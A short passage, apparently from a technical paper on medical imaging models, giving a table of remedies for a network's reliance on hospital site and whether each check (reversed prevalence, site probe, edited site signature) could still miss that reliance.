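The table shows whether a network could pass each test while still relying on the site.

| Remedy | Reversed prevalence | Site probe | Edited site signature |
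|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence balancing | Yes, if it relies on an unrecorded scanner or ward | Unlikely, because the site usually remains readable | Yes, if the edit leaves its clue in place |
| Penalty that ignores the label | Yes, if developers look only for a fall in AUC | Yes, if the probe is too weak | Yes, if the edit leaves its clue in place |
| Penalty given the label | Yes, if it uses the site to even out differences in severity | Yes, if the probe is too weak | Yes, if the edit leaves its clue in place |
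| ComBat that ignores the label | Yes, if developers look only for a fall in AUC | Yes, if the probe is linear | Yes, if the edit leaves its clue in place |
| Recalibration by recorded site | Yes, as long as each site keeps its signature | Unlikely, because the representation is unchanged | Unlikely, if the recorded site stays the same during the edit |
| Training on edited images | Unlikely, if its remaining clue differs between sites | Unlikely, unless the edits also hid the site | Yes, if the same program makes the test images |
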